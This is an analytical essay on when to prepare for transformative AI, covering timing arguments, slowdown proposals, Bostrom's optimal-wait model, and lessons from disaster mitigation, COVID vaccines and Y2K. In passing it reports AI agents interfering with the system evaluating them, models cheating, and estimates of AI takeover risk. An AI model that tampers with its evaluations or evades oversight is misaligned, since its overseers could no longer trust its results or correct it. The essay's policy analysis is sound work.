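How much people gain by waiting depends on the kind of work. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, July 2014) describes five effects of timing, and only one favours delay.

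The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Toby Ord calls this problem *nearsightedness*. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may find that another kind matters more, that companies would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more.

*Course setting* means noticing that an effort is headed the wrong way and redirecting it, which saves more work the earlier it happens. *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. *Growth* is work that produces more money or people later. Ord thought that one early hour spent building a movement could yield a hundred later hours. *Serial depth* applies to work that must be done in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

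Ord was least sure about the argument from serial depth, meaning that some steps must be done in order, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. The argument is probably stronger for governments than he thought. An inspectorate needs a law before it can have a budget, a budget before it can hire, and staff before it can write procedures. Extra money shortens these stages only a little.

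Ord found it plausible that specific research done too early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He made some exceptions, since early research can show whether a danger is real and attract academics to the subject. He also thought money, advocates and political influence were safe to build up early, because people can redirect them when the danger becomes clearer. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar flexibility. Its founders in 2023 could not have known which models it would be testing in 2026, but its testers can move to new models.

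In 2014 Ord recommended about a decade of course setting, self-improvement and growth, followed by more research on specific risks in later decades. At the time, a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040. The decade he set aside ended in 2024, so even on his schedule, with a median now twelve years away, much of the direct work is due.

### Hedging and long projects

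In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by putting more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, and that they undervalue projects that take five years or more.

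Such projects can compound. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his earlier book on existential risk, because he feared AI would arrive first.

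All of these examples succeeded, and Ord doesn't count the organisations, fields and books from the same years that failed. For most new ventures, the risk of ordinary failure probably reduces the expected benefit more than the one-in-five chance of being late does. He does count an advantage of acting now: fewer people work on AI safety than will later, so each achieves more. Given this and the risk of being late, he guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time.

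### Whether short timelines deserve priority

*Leverage* is how much good a given effort does in a scenario if that scenario happens. It corresponds to bₜ in the formula, and planners still have to multiply it by the scenario's probability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors call rough, compares leverage in three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 (short), 2035 (medium) or 2045 (long).

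Two common reasons to prioritize the short scenario are that fewer people are preparing for it and that AI takeover is more likely in it, so there is more risk to remove. But a longer wait gives people who work on AI risk time to learn more and to build up money and staff. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six.

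Preventing a takeover is worth more if the world that survives is a good one, which the authors think people have neglected. The value of the work is therefore the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. To compare the value of that future across the scenarios, each author estimated four probabilities and multiplied them.

| Chance, assuming AI does not take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
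|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%; 80% | 80%; 87% | 75%; 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic | 97%; 99% | 96%; 97% | 95%; 96% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57%; 16% | 65%; 20% | 55%; 14% |
| Society reflects well on its values and reconciles different ones | 50%; 35% | 55%; 42% | 40%; 40% |
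| Published product | 0.21; 0.044 | 0.27; 0.068 | 0.14; 0.043 |

Both authors rated 2035 highest. One put it 29% above 2027 and the other 54%, which they summarise as 30% to 50%. They also put it 55% to 90% above 2045, but the first author's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14. Correcting this would lower the top of that range to about 75%.

They rate the short scenario lower mainly because a few people could seize power during sudden progress, and the long scenario lower mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence. However, the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes mostly from the rows on values and reflection. Without those two rows, 2035 is only 4% better for one author and 6% better for the other. The first author calls the numbers in both "illegible guesses", and the second is particularly unsure about the last row. They acknowledge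 that they could easily have ranked 2027 highest on a different day, and they consider the method more important than the result.

Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario. Aiming at 2027 would do more good only if the researcher could reduce the risk in the 2027 scenario by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The authors find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this. They advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because funders probably can't do the same when new projects could hardly use tens of billions of dollars well in so short a time. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, the authors tentatively recommend planning for about 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover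 if AI comes later.

A government's existing experts can work on the short scenario, while most of its money will buy capacity that takes years to build. Since the note appeared in January, METR's evidence of faster development has made the short scenario more likely, but the deadline in that scenario is now only thirteen months away.

### Building brakes before they are needed

Christiano doubts an assumption behind many plans for AI, that developers can slow down once the danger is obvious. In a November interview (Patel 2026, *We could be 12 months away from AIs*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if developers don't slow down. He described the chance of an AI takeover in that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

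Christiano expects that a company trying to stop in the middle of such rapid progress would have too little security, so a very powerful model, or the methods for building it, could leak or fall into a rival's hands. Its ways of assessing risk may also be too immature to reveal that anything is wrong. Patel summarises Christiano's remedy as a pause in improving algorithms until companies can protect their models and research secrets. 80,000 Hours proposes more broadly that developers slow down now until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow or stop later. Christiano was more tentative in his first public lecture that month. Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that fixes for models that cheat are promising but partial, and that developers "may need to slow down or stop".

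Theft is central to his case because a company whose model is stolen can no longer choose to stop. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that if a company pauses over a dangerous model and thieves then take it, the company is in a close race with someone less able to handle it safely. He thinks a company has some chance of protecting a model from a determined state if it uses the model only internally, but almost none if the model runs in cloud data centres around the world.

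Slowing down raises P(A > d), the chance of finishing before AI arrives, for every other preparation. If the median wait for AI is two years, a two-year security programme has a 50% chance of finishing in time. If a slowdown doubled the median wait to four years, that chance would rise to 74%. But a slowdown itself requires coordination. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September "We can't pause," because China will not. Better security would weaken his objection, since Chinese developers have advanced partly by copying American models.

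Supporters of slowing down disagree about how far to go. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants capabilities to grow more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, but considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that reducing the risk to a very small level will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly if the talks failed. A third proposal, in *an ai slowdown is better than a pause*, is to spread as much progress as was made in 2025 over five to ten years. Starting early and going slowly throughout would mean nobody had to judge the right moment to stop.

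A less demanding option is to develop the ability to slow AI development without using it yet. People who disagree about whether to slow down today can agree on this step. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it. Leading figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, reproduced by Jack Clark of Anthropic, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

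In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman, the former anti-money-laundering official, argues that Washington and Beijing should negotiate when to use such brakes, not how fast AI should advance. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their evaluations, or a jump in computing use. When the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified work before anyone reached it. Neither would have to trust the other or share its values, as long as cheating was likely enough to be detected and the consequences serious enough to deter it.

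Two of Wagman's warning signs have arguably appeared already. METR found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents interfered with the system evaluating them in the Hugging Face incident. If the two governments signed her pact today, American developers might have to slow down at once, which gives Washington a reason not to sign. Rivals can agree on triggers most easily before either knows who will have to stop first, so the best time for such a pact may have been a year or two ago. Many of the signs are visible only inside companies, so the pact would also need evaluators or devices that both governments accept.

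### What delay costs

Slowing AI down also postpones its benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to measure how much that delay would harm people, counting only those alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that stayed under control could cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

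Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so that they would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once lengthens the average life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model also allows for waiting while safety improves. People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r. The best wait is

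t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if the result is negative. Some worked values:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if it goes very fast.

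These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because he treats death as equally likely at every age, but only about 0.76% of the world's population actually dies each year. With the actual rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years. Eleven is somewhat too high, since today's population would die faster as it aged, but fewer people would die during a short delay than his simplest model implies. Counting future generations would also favour longer waits, because they would have much more to lose from extinction than from a delay.

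In a fuller model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI and before they release it, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is almost the reverse of Christiano's order. Bostrom's pause would come when Christiano expects efforts to slow down to fail, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors. If Christiano is right about security, Bostrom's plan also depends on preparations that have to start now. Most of those preparations, such as drafting a pact or building verification devices, don't delay AI, so the harms Bostrom attributes to delay apply only to the slowdown.

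### Stale plans, bad rules, nearer harms and false alarms

Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models, so a technical plan from that time for controlling AI would be of little use today. Staff, legal powers and working contacts between governments stay useful much longer, and people who have rehearsed an old plan can revise it faster than beginners can write a new one. Detailed plans based on current techniques are most useful if transformative AI arrives soon, because they would have little time to go out of date.

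Early rules may lock in mistakes. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Companies might fill in forms instead of reducing risks. Research might move to the military or to less careful countries. A temporary halt might become permanent. Computing power could also build up during a pause and cause a more sudden jump afterwards. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that bad rules usually just slow things down. Grace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for a very long time, because people won't forget such a valuable technology.

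Grace's reply answers the worry about lost benefits, but not Bostrom's examples of bad rules that make AI itself more dangerous. Governments can reduce that danger by drafting rules now without adopting them, by adding end dates, and by making limits adjustable, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did.

**Work on nearer harms requires the same people.** A government that assigns its few AI specialists to a danger that may be decades away has fewer to deal with today's AI-assisted fraud and hacking. This loss is part of c in the formula. The money involved is small. According to 80,000 Hours, the US government spends 25 times as much on military marching bands as on its AI safety institute. Skilled people are scarcer than money, so it is better to give them work that helps with both problems. Staff who test whether a model can break into computer networks are useful against criminals today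 and against more powerful systems later. An office that planned only for superintelligence would be much harder to justify to victims of fraud.

Warnings that don't come true damage credibility. Bostrom fears that if people call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the public will ignore later warnings. An early pause that seemed pointless could have the same effect. Even an accurate warning can look false. If the risk of a takeover were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of no takeover within three years.

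Christiano's statements show how hard such warnings are to judge. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, Infobae reports. In November he told an audience that the risk of a takeover within three years was high and that an AI accident was the most likely cause of their deaths. His tone may have changed more than his estimate, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. He acknowledged having no quantitative model and no comparable past cases to draw on.

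Ord suggests giving a range of dates instead of a single year. He wants a minister to understand that transformative AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. This makes the warning somewhat less urgent, but nobody can call it wrong if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2028. It also helps to recommend measures that would be worth having even if the warning proved false.

### Preparations for any date

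Some measures are useful whenever transformative AI arrives, while others pay off only in one scenario. The classification below draws partly on Forethought's examples.

| Preparation | When it is most useful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Any date | A developer can hold a model back only if nobody can steal it |
| Staff who can test models and investigate incidents | Any date | They can move to new systems as AI changes |
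| Devices that verify what AI chips are doing | Any date after the first few years | They take long to develop, and engineers must update them for new chips |
| Detailed safety plans based on current techniques | Around 2027 | The techniques may soon be out of date |
| Investments in today's leading AI companies, to pay for safety work | Around 2027 | Competitors may overtake them, or their share prices may crash |
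| Outreach to students and support for junior politicians | 2035 or later | Careers take a decade or more to bring influence |
| A strong AI safety community in China | 2035 or later | It takes years to build, and Chinese developers are more likely to lead by then |

Measures that would help whenever transformative AI arrives are the safest place to start, but a government that funded only those would neglect the long projects that Ord thinks people undervalue.

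Laws can also work for many possible arrival dates if officials can adjust them. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggests requiring AI companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on serving customers, which would limit how much they could use to develop stronger models. A regulator could set the share low at first and raise it if AI began to improve itself too quickly, whether that happened in 2028 or 2040. To enforce the rule, the regulator would need to distinguish computing used to serve customers from computing used for research inside a data centre, so it would depend on devices like Milton's.

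## What preparation achieved in pandemics, disasters and Y2K

The benefit of preparing is easier to judge for dangers that have already occurred. Researchers have tried to measure it for floods, storms, earthquakes and epidemics. People still argue about how much it helped with Y2K, the computer fault that threatened worldwide disruption at the start of 2000.

### Savings from disaster mitigation

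The best-known figures come from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020), which summarizes American research funded by three federal agencies and four private sponsors. The table shows how many dollars of future loss each dollar spent on protection prevents.

| Hazard | Current building codes instead of those of about 1990 | New buildings stronger than the code requires | Strengthening private buildings | Strengthening utilities and transport | Federal grants |
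|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flooding | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Hurricane surge | Not studied | 7 | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied |
| Wind | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Earthquake | 12 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Wildfire near homes | Not studied | 4 | 2 | Not studied | 3 |
| All hazards studied | 11 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Most of these savings are estimates from models, because most of the floods and earthquakes have not happened yet. The researchers estimated how often each hazard strikes a place and how much damage it would do with and without the protection. They added up the difference over the life of a building, which the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) puts at 75 years, and discounted later savings by 2.2% a year.

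The discount rate greatly affects the estimated return over 75 years. A dollar saved every year for that long is worth about $37 today at 2.2%, but only about $14 at 7%, a rate the White House budget office has used. A measure that returned $6 per dollar at 2.2% would return about $2.30 at 7%. The institute found that the measures still save more than they cost at the higher rate.

Returns on individual projects varied far more than the averages suggest. Flood protection for water and sewage plants in Greenville, North Carolina, returned $31 per dollar, while a rebuilt bridge in New Mexico returned 20 cents. Some of the averages also leave out places where the work would lose money, so they show what well-chosen projects return. The figure of 4 for wildfire in new buildings covers only the roughly 10,000 census blocks, out of 47,870, where following the wildfire code would pay for itself.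 The equivalent figure for earthquakes covers about 400 counties and leaves out about 2,700 where the existing code is already strict enough.

The results for grants depend heavily on the value placed on preventing deaths and injuries. Public bodies spent $13.6 billion on wind protection such as shutters and safe rooms, for an estimated benefit of $70 billion. Of that, $62 billion came from preventing deaths, injuries and psychological trauma. The other benefits come to about 60 cents per dollar spent.

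The researchers also left out some benefits, including the survival of local cultures, ecosystems and family heirlooms. They did not estimate the return on warning systems or on businesses' plans to keep operating after a disaster, even though these are closer to the work of a government office than stronger roofs are. People often apply such figures too broadly. An earlier study by the institute found that one agency's grants saved $4 per dollar spent, and advocates then cited that figure for every kind of mitigation.

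Single success stories are even less reliable. Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening a brewery in Los Angeles just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and, according to the National Institute of Building Sciences, saved $2 billion. Companies that strengthened buildings where no earthquake followed have no such savings to report. The models correct for this by multiplying each loss by its yearly probability, which engineers can estimate from long records of past floods and earthquakes but could only guess for a danger without a record.

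### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses recorded damage rather than a model. It compares American counties over time to see whether damage fell after the federal government spent more on flood control, hazard mitigation and emergency planning. Governments tend to spend more after a disaster, and a bad period is usually followed by a milder one, so the spending can look more effective than it was. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for earlier damage, which lowered their estimate of the spending's effect by about a fifth.

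They found that 1% more preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. That means $6.7 million of spending prevented $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Including later terms raised their estimate to about $15, assuming 4% interest and that the protection wears out by 6% a year. Their standard error implies a wide 95% range of roughly $3 to $27, even if the interest and wear rates are right.

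The $15 is an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next dollar would probably achieve less if governments had already funded the most urgent projects. They also found no detectable effect from spending meant to improve emergency response, such as training firefighters. But they measured damage to property and crops, while a good emergency response mainly saves lives.

Politicians had little reason to prepare for disasters, even when the return was high. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. In presidential elections, voters rewarded the party in power for relief spending but showed no response to preparedness spending. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief.

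Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters do not reward preparedness. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so slow results are probably not the main reason. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Voters did reward money paid directly to individuals, but relief that went to whole communities had no detectable effect on votes. Preparedness has the same political weakness because it mostly produces shared benefits such as flood walls.

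Better information might slightly reduce opposition to preparedness spending. Later research described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) suggests that people oppose it because they know little about its benefits, not because they have never lived through a disaster.

### How earlier research helped to produce COVID-19 vaccines

Vaccines usually take years to develop and test, but the first two mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took less than a year (Park, Lagniton and colleagues, 2021, *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*). In *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) explain that much of the scientific work was already done when the virus appeared. They were part of the team from the US National Institutes of Health, Moderna and several universities that developed one of the vaccines.

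The team had chosen MERS, a coronavirus that has infected people since 2012, as a model for its group of viruses. Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. Research on another virus, RSV, had shown that a vaccine works better if it presents this kind of protein in its original shape. The team found two small changes that kept the MERS spike in its original shape, and the same changes worked on the spikes of two other coronaviruses.

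They then combined this design with mRNA, which carries instructions for the body's own cells to make the protein. The resulting MERS vaccine protected mice from a lethal dose of the virus. mRNA also saved time in manufacturing, because a factory can produce it in weeks, while preparing to make a vaccine from the protein itself typically takes more than a year.

| Date in 2020 | Step in developing Moderna's vaccine | Days since the genome's release |
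|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists release the genome of the new virus | 0 |
| 11 January | The team adds the two changes to the new spike, on a computer | 1 |
| 15 January | Production for human trials begins | 5 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives the vaccine | 66 |
| 29 May | Second phase of trials begins | 140 |
| 27 July | Final phase begins, with about 30,000 volunteers | 199 |
| 18 December | The United States authorises the vaccine | 343 |

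The earlier research mainly shortened the first 66 days. Trials took up most of the other 277, and they were fast for other reasons. Governments paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked, companies overlapped steps they normally take in sequence, and the virus was so common that the trials quickly recorded enough infections to produce a result.

Other vaccines give some idea of what would have happened without the mRNA work. The Chinese company Sinopharm used the much older method of growing the virus and killing it, and the United Arab Emirates approved its vaccine on 9 December 2020, nine days before the United States authorised Moderna's. The mRNA research may therefore have done more to improve the vaccines than to speed up the arrival of the first one. In their main trials, the two mRNA vaccines prevented about 95% and 94% of COVID-19 cases, according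 to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*, and Sinopharm's prevented a little under 80%. Sinopharm's vaccine also had preparation behind it, since Chinese researchers had tested a killed-virus vaccine against SARS on people in 2004.

Success was far from certain at the time. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*, a review from March 2020, noted that no mRNA vaccine had ever reached the market. In May 2020, *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19* was pessimistic because SARS and MERS still had no vaccine after 18 and 8 years. Another mRNA vaccine, from the German company CureVac, used the same two changes to the spike but was only 48% effective. Decades of HIV research have not produced a vaccine. An account that begins with Moderna's success leaves out these failures, so it cannot show the average return on vaccine research.

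Preparation still probably saved a great many lives in this case. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use, or more than a million a month, so getting effective vaccines even a few weeks earlier would have made a large difference. Corbett and colleagues want scientists to do similar work on the 24 other families of viruses known to infect people. Most of those families may never cause a pandemic, but nobody can tell in advance which will. Governments have been slower to prepare for sharing vaccines, and the WHO Pandemic Agreement is still not in force.

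### Whether readiness scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes

In October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19, a group of American and British organisations published the Global Health Security Index. It gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for how well it could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, with about twice the average score, and then suffered one of the world's highest death tolls from the disease.

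The early statistics looked just as bad for the index. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their deaths per million people up to July 2020. Countries with better index scores tended to have slightly more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's own assessment of readiness, the correlation was 0.37. The two sets of scores correlated closely with each other (0.82), so agreement between experts about which countries were ready did not show that they were right. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* describes similarly poor results for the index in a study of 195 countries and another of 38 mostly rich ones.

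However, countries with high scores also tend to have older populations and to count their dead more carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills 8% of the old people and 0.2% of the young people it infects in an unprepared country, and that preparation halves both risks. If 20% of people are old in the prepared country and 5% in the unprepared one, the disease kills 0.88% of those infected in the prepared country and 0.59% in the unprepared one. The prepared country has the higher death rate even though preparation halved the risk at every age. If the unprepared country also records only a third of its deaths, its rate appears to be 0.20%, less than a quarter of the prepared country's.

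*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* cites estimates that the true worldwide death toll was at least three times the reported toll, and links better preparation to more complete records. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) examined 85 countries using a measure of how often infected people died instead of recovering. In a simple comparison, readiness scores had a stronger link to severe outcomes than any other factor they studied, but most of that link disappeared after they adjusted for age and how early the epidemic began. They also found fewer unexplained extra deaths in countries with high scores, which suggests that those countries missed fewer COVID-19 deaths.

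This rebuts the claim that readiness, as the index measures it, made things worse, but it doesn't show that readiness helped. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for age and unreported deaths and found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates. Some of the researchers worked for organisations that produce the index, though that doesn't make the corrections wrong. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no clear link between readiness scores and infection or fatality rates, but it did find fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other.

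The result can also depend on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between scores and deaths per person was 0.52, so countries with better scores tended to have more deaths. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, as the index's designers would have expected. The virus reached some well-connected western countries first, and vaccines later helped countries that could distribute them quickly. With so few countries, a few unusual cases could also have changed the correlations.

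None of these studies can isolate the effect of preparation, because countries with high scores were also richer and differed in many other ways. They show that a readiness score is weak evidence of what a government will do, since leaders can ignore even excellent laboratories and a written plan. Scores are more useful for finding gaps, such as a missing laboratory, than for predicting which country will cope best. The World Internet Conference's survey of AI governance in 24 countries also relies on public documents, and no emergency has yet tested its ratings.

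### Why people still argue about Y2K

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they would treat the year as 1900. Engineers feared errors in banking, power supply, transport and defence. The research firm IDC estimated that organisations worldwide spent $308 billion on the problem. Of that, the United States spent $134 billion before the date and $13 billion on repairs in the following two years.

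Very little went wrong. Some radiation monitoring equipment at a Japanese nuclear plant failed just after midnight, without endangering anyone. The United States lost much of the information from some of its spy satellites for about three days because of a faulty Y2K fix. The most harmful failure may have been in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the fault until May.

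Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point to places that prepared much less. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late, spent little and had only minor problems. In the United States, only 28% of schools had their most important systems ready by September 1999, and about 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing. On the first working day of 2000, the government's Small Business Administration received about 40 calls reporting computer problems, roughly the usual number. Quiggin concluded that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

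These comparisons are better than none, but the places that did little to prepare still benefited from work done elsewhere. Software companies sent the same corrections to customers in every country, and those who started late could copy methods others had paid to develop. Schools and small shops also depended less on old, custom programs than large banks did, so the fact that they avoided serious problems is weak evidence about what would have happened if the banks had done nothing.

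Defenders of the Y2K effort reply that engineers found and corrected many real faults when they set clocks forward in tests. But the tests did not show how much harm those faults would have done or how quickly staff could have repaired them later. The American spending would have been worthwhile if it prevented losses of more than about 1.4% of one year's national output, and nobody has been able to show whether it did. Some of the money also bought new computers that organisations would soon have needed anyway.

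When a disaster doesn't happen, it is hard to settle whether preparation was needed. If people prevent a disaster, the danger looks exaggerated afterwards, a problem often called the *preparedness paradox*, but the outcome would look the same if the danger had been small all along. Y2K was unusually easy to prepare for, since everyone knew the date, understood the fault and could test a repair in advance. Both sides of the dispute could be partly right, because the value of early repairs varied so much between systems. A shop could easily correct a wrong invoice date in January, while a bank that lost track of its customers' accounts might not have had time to recover.
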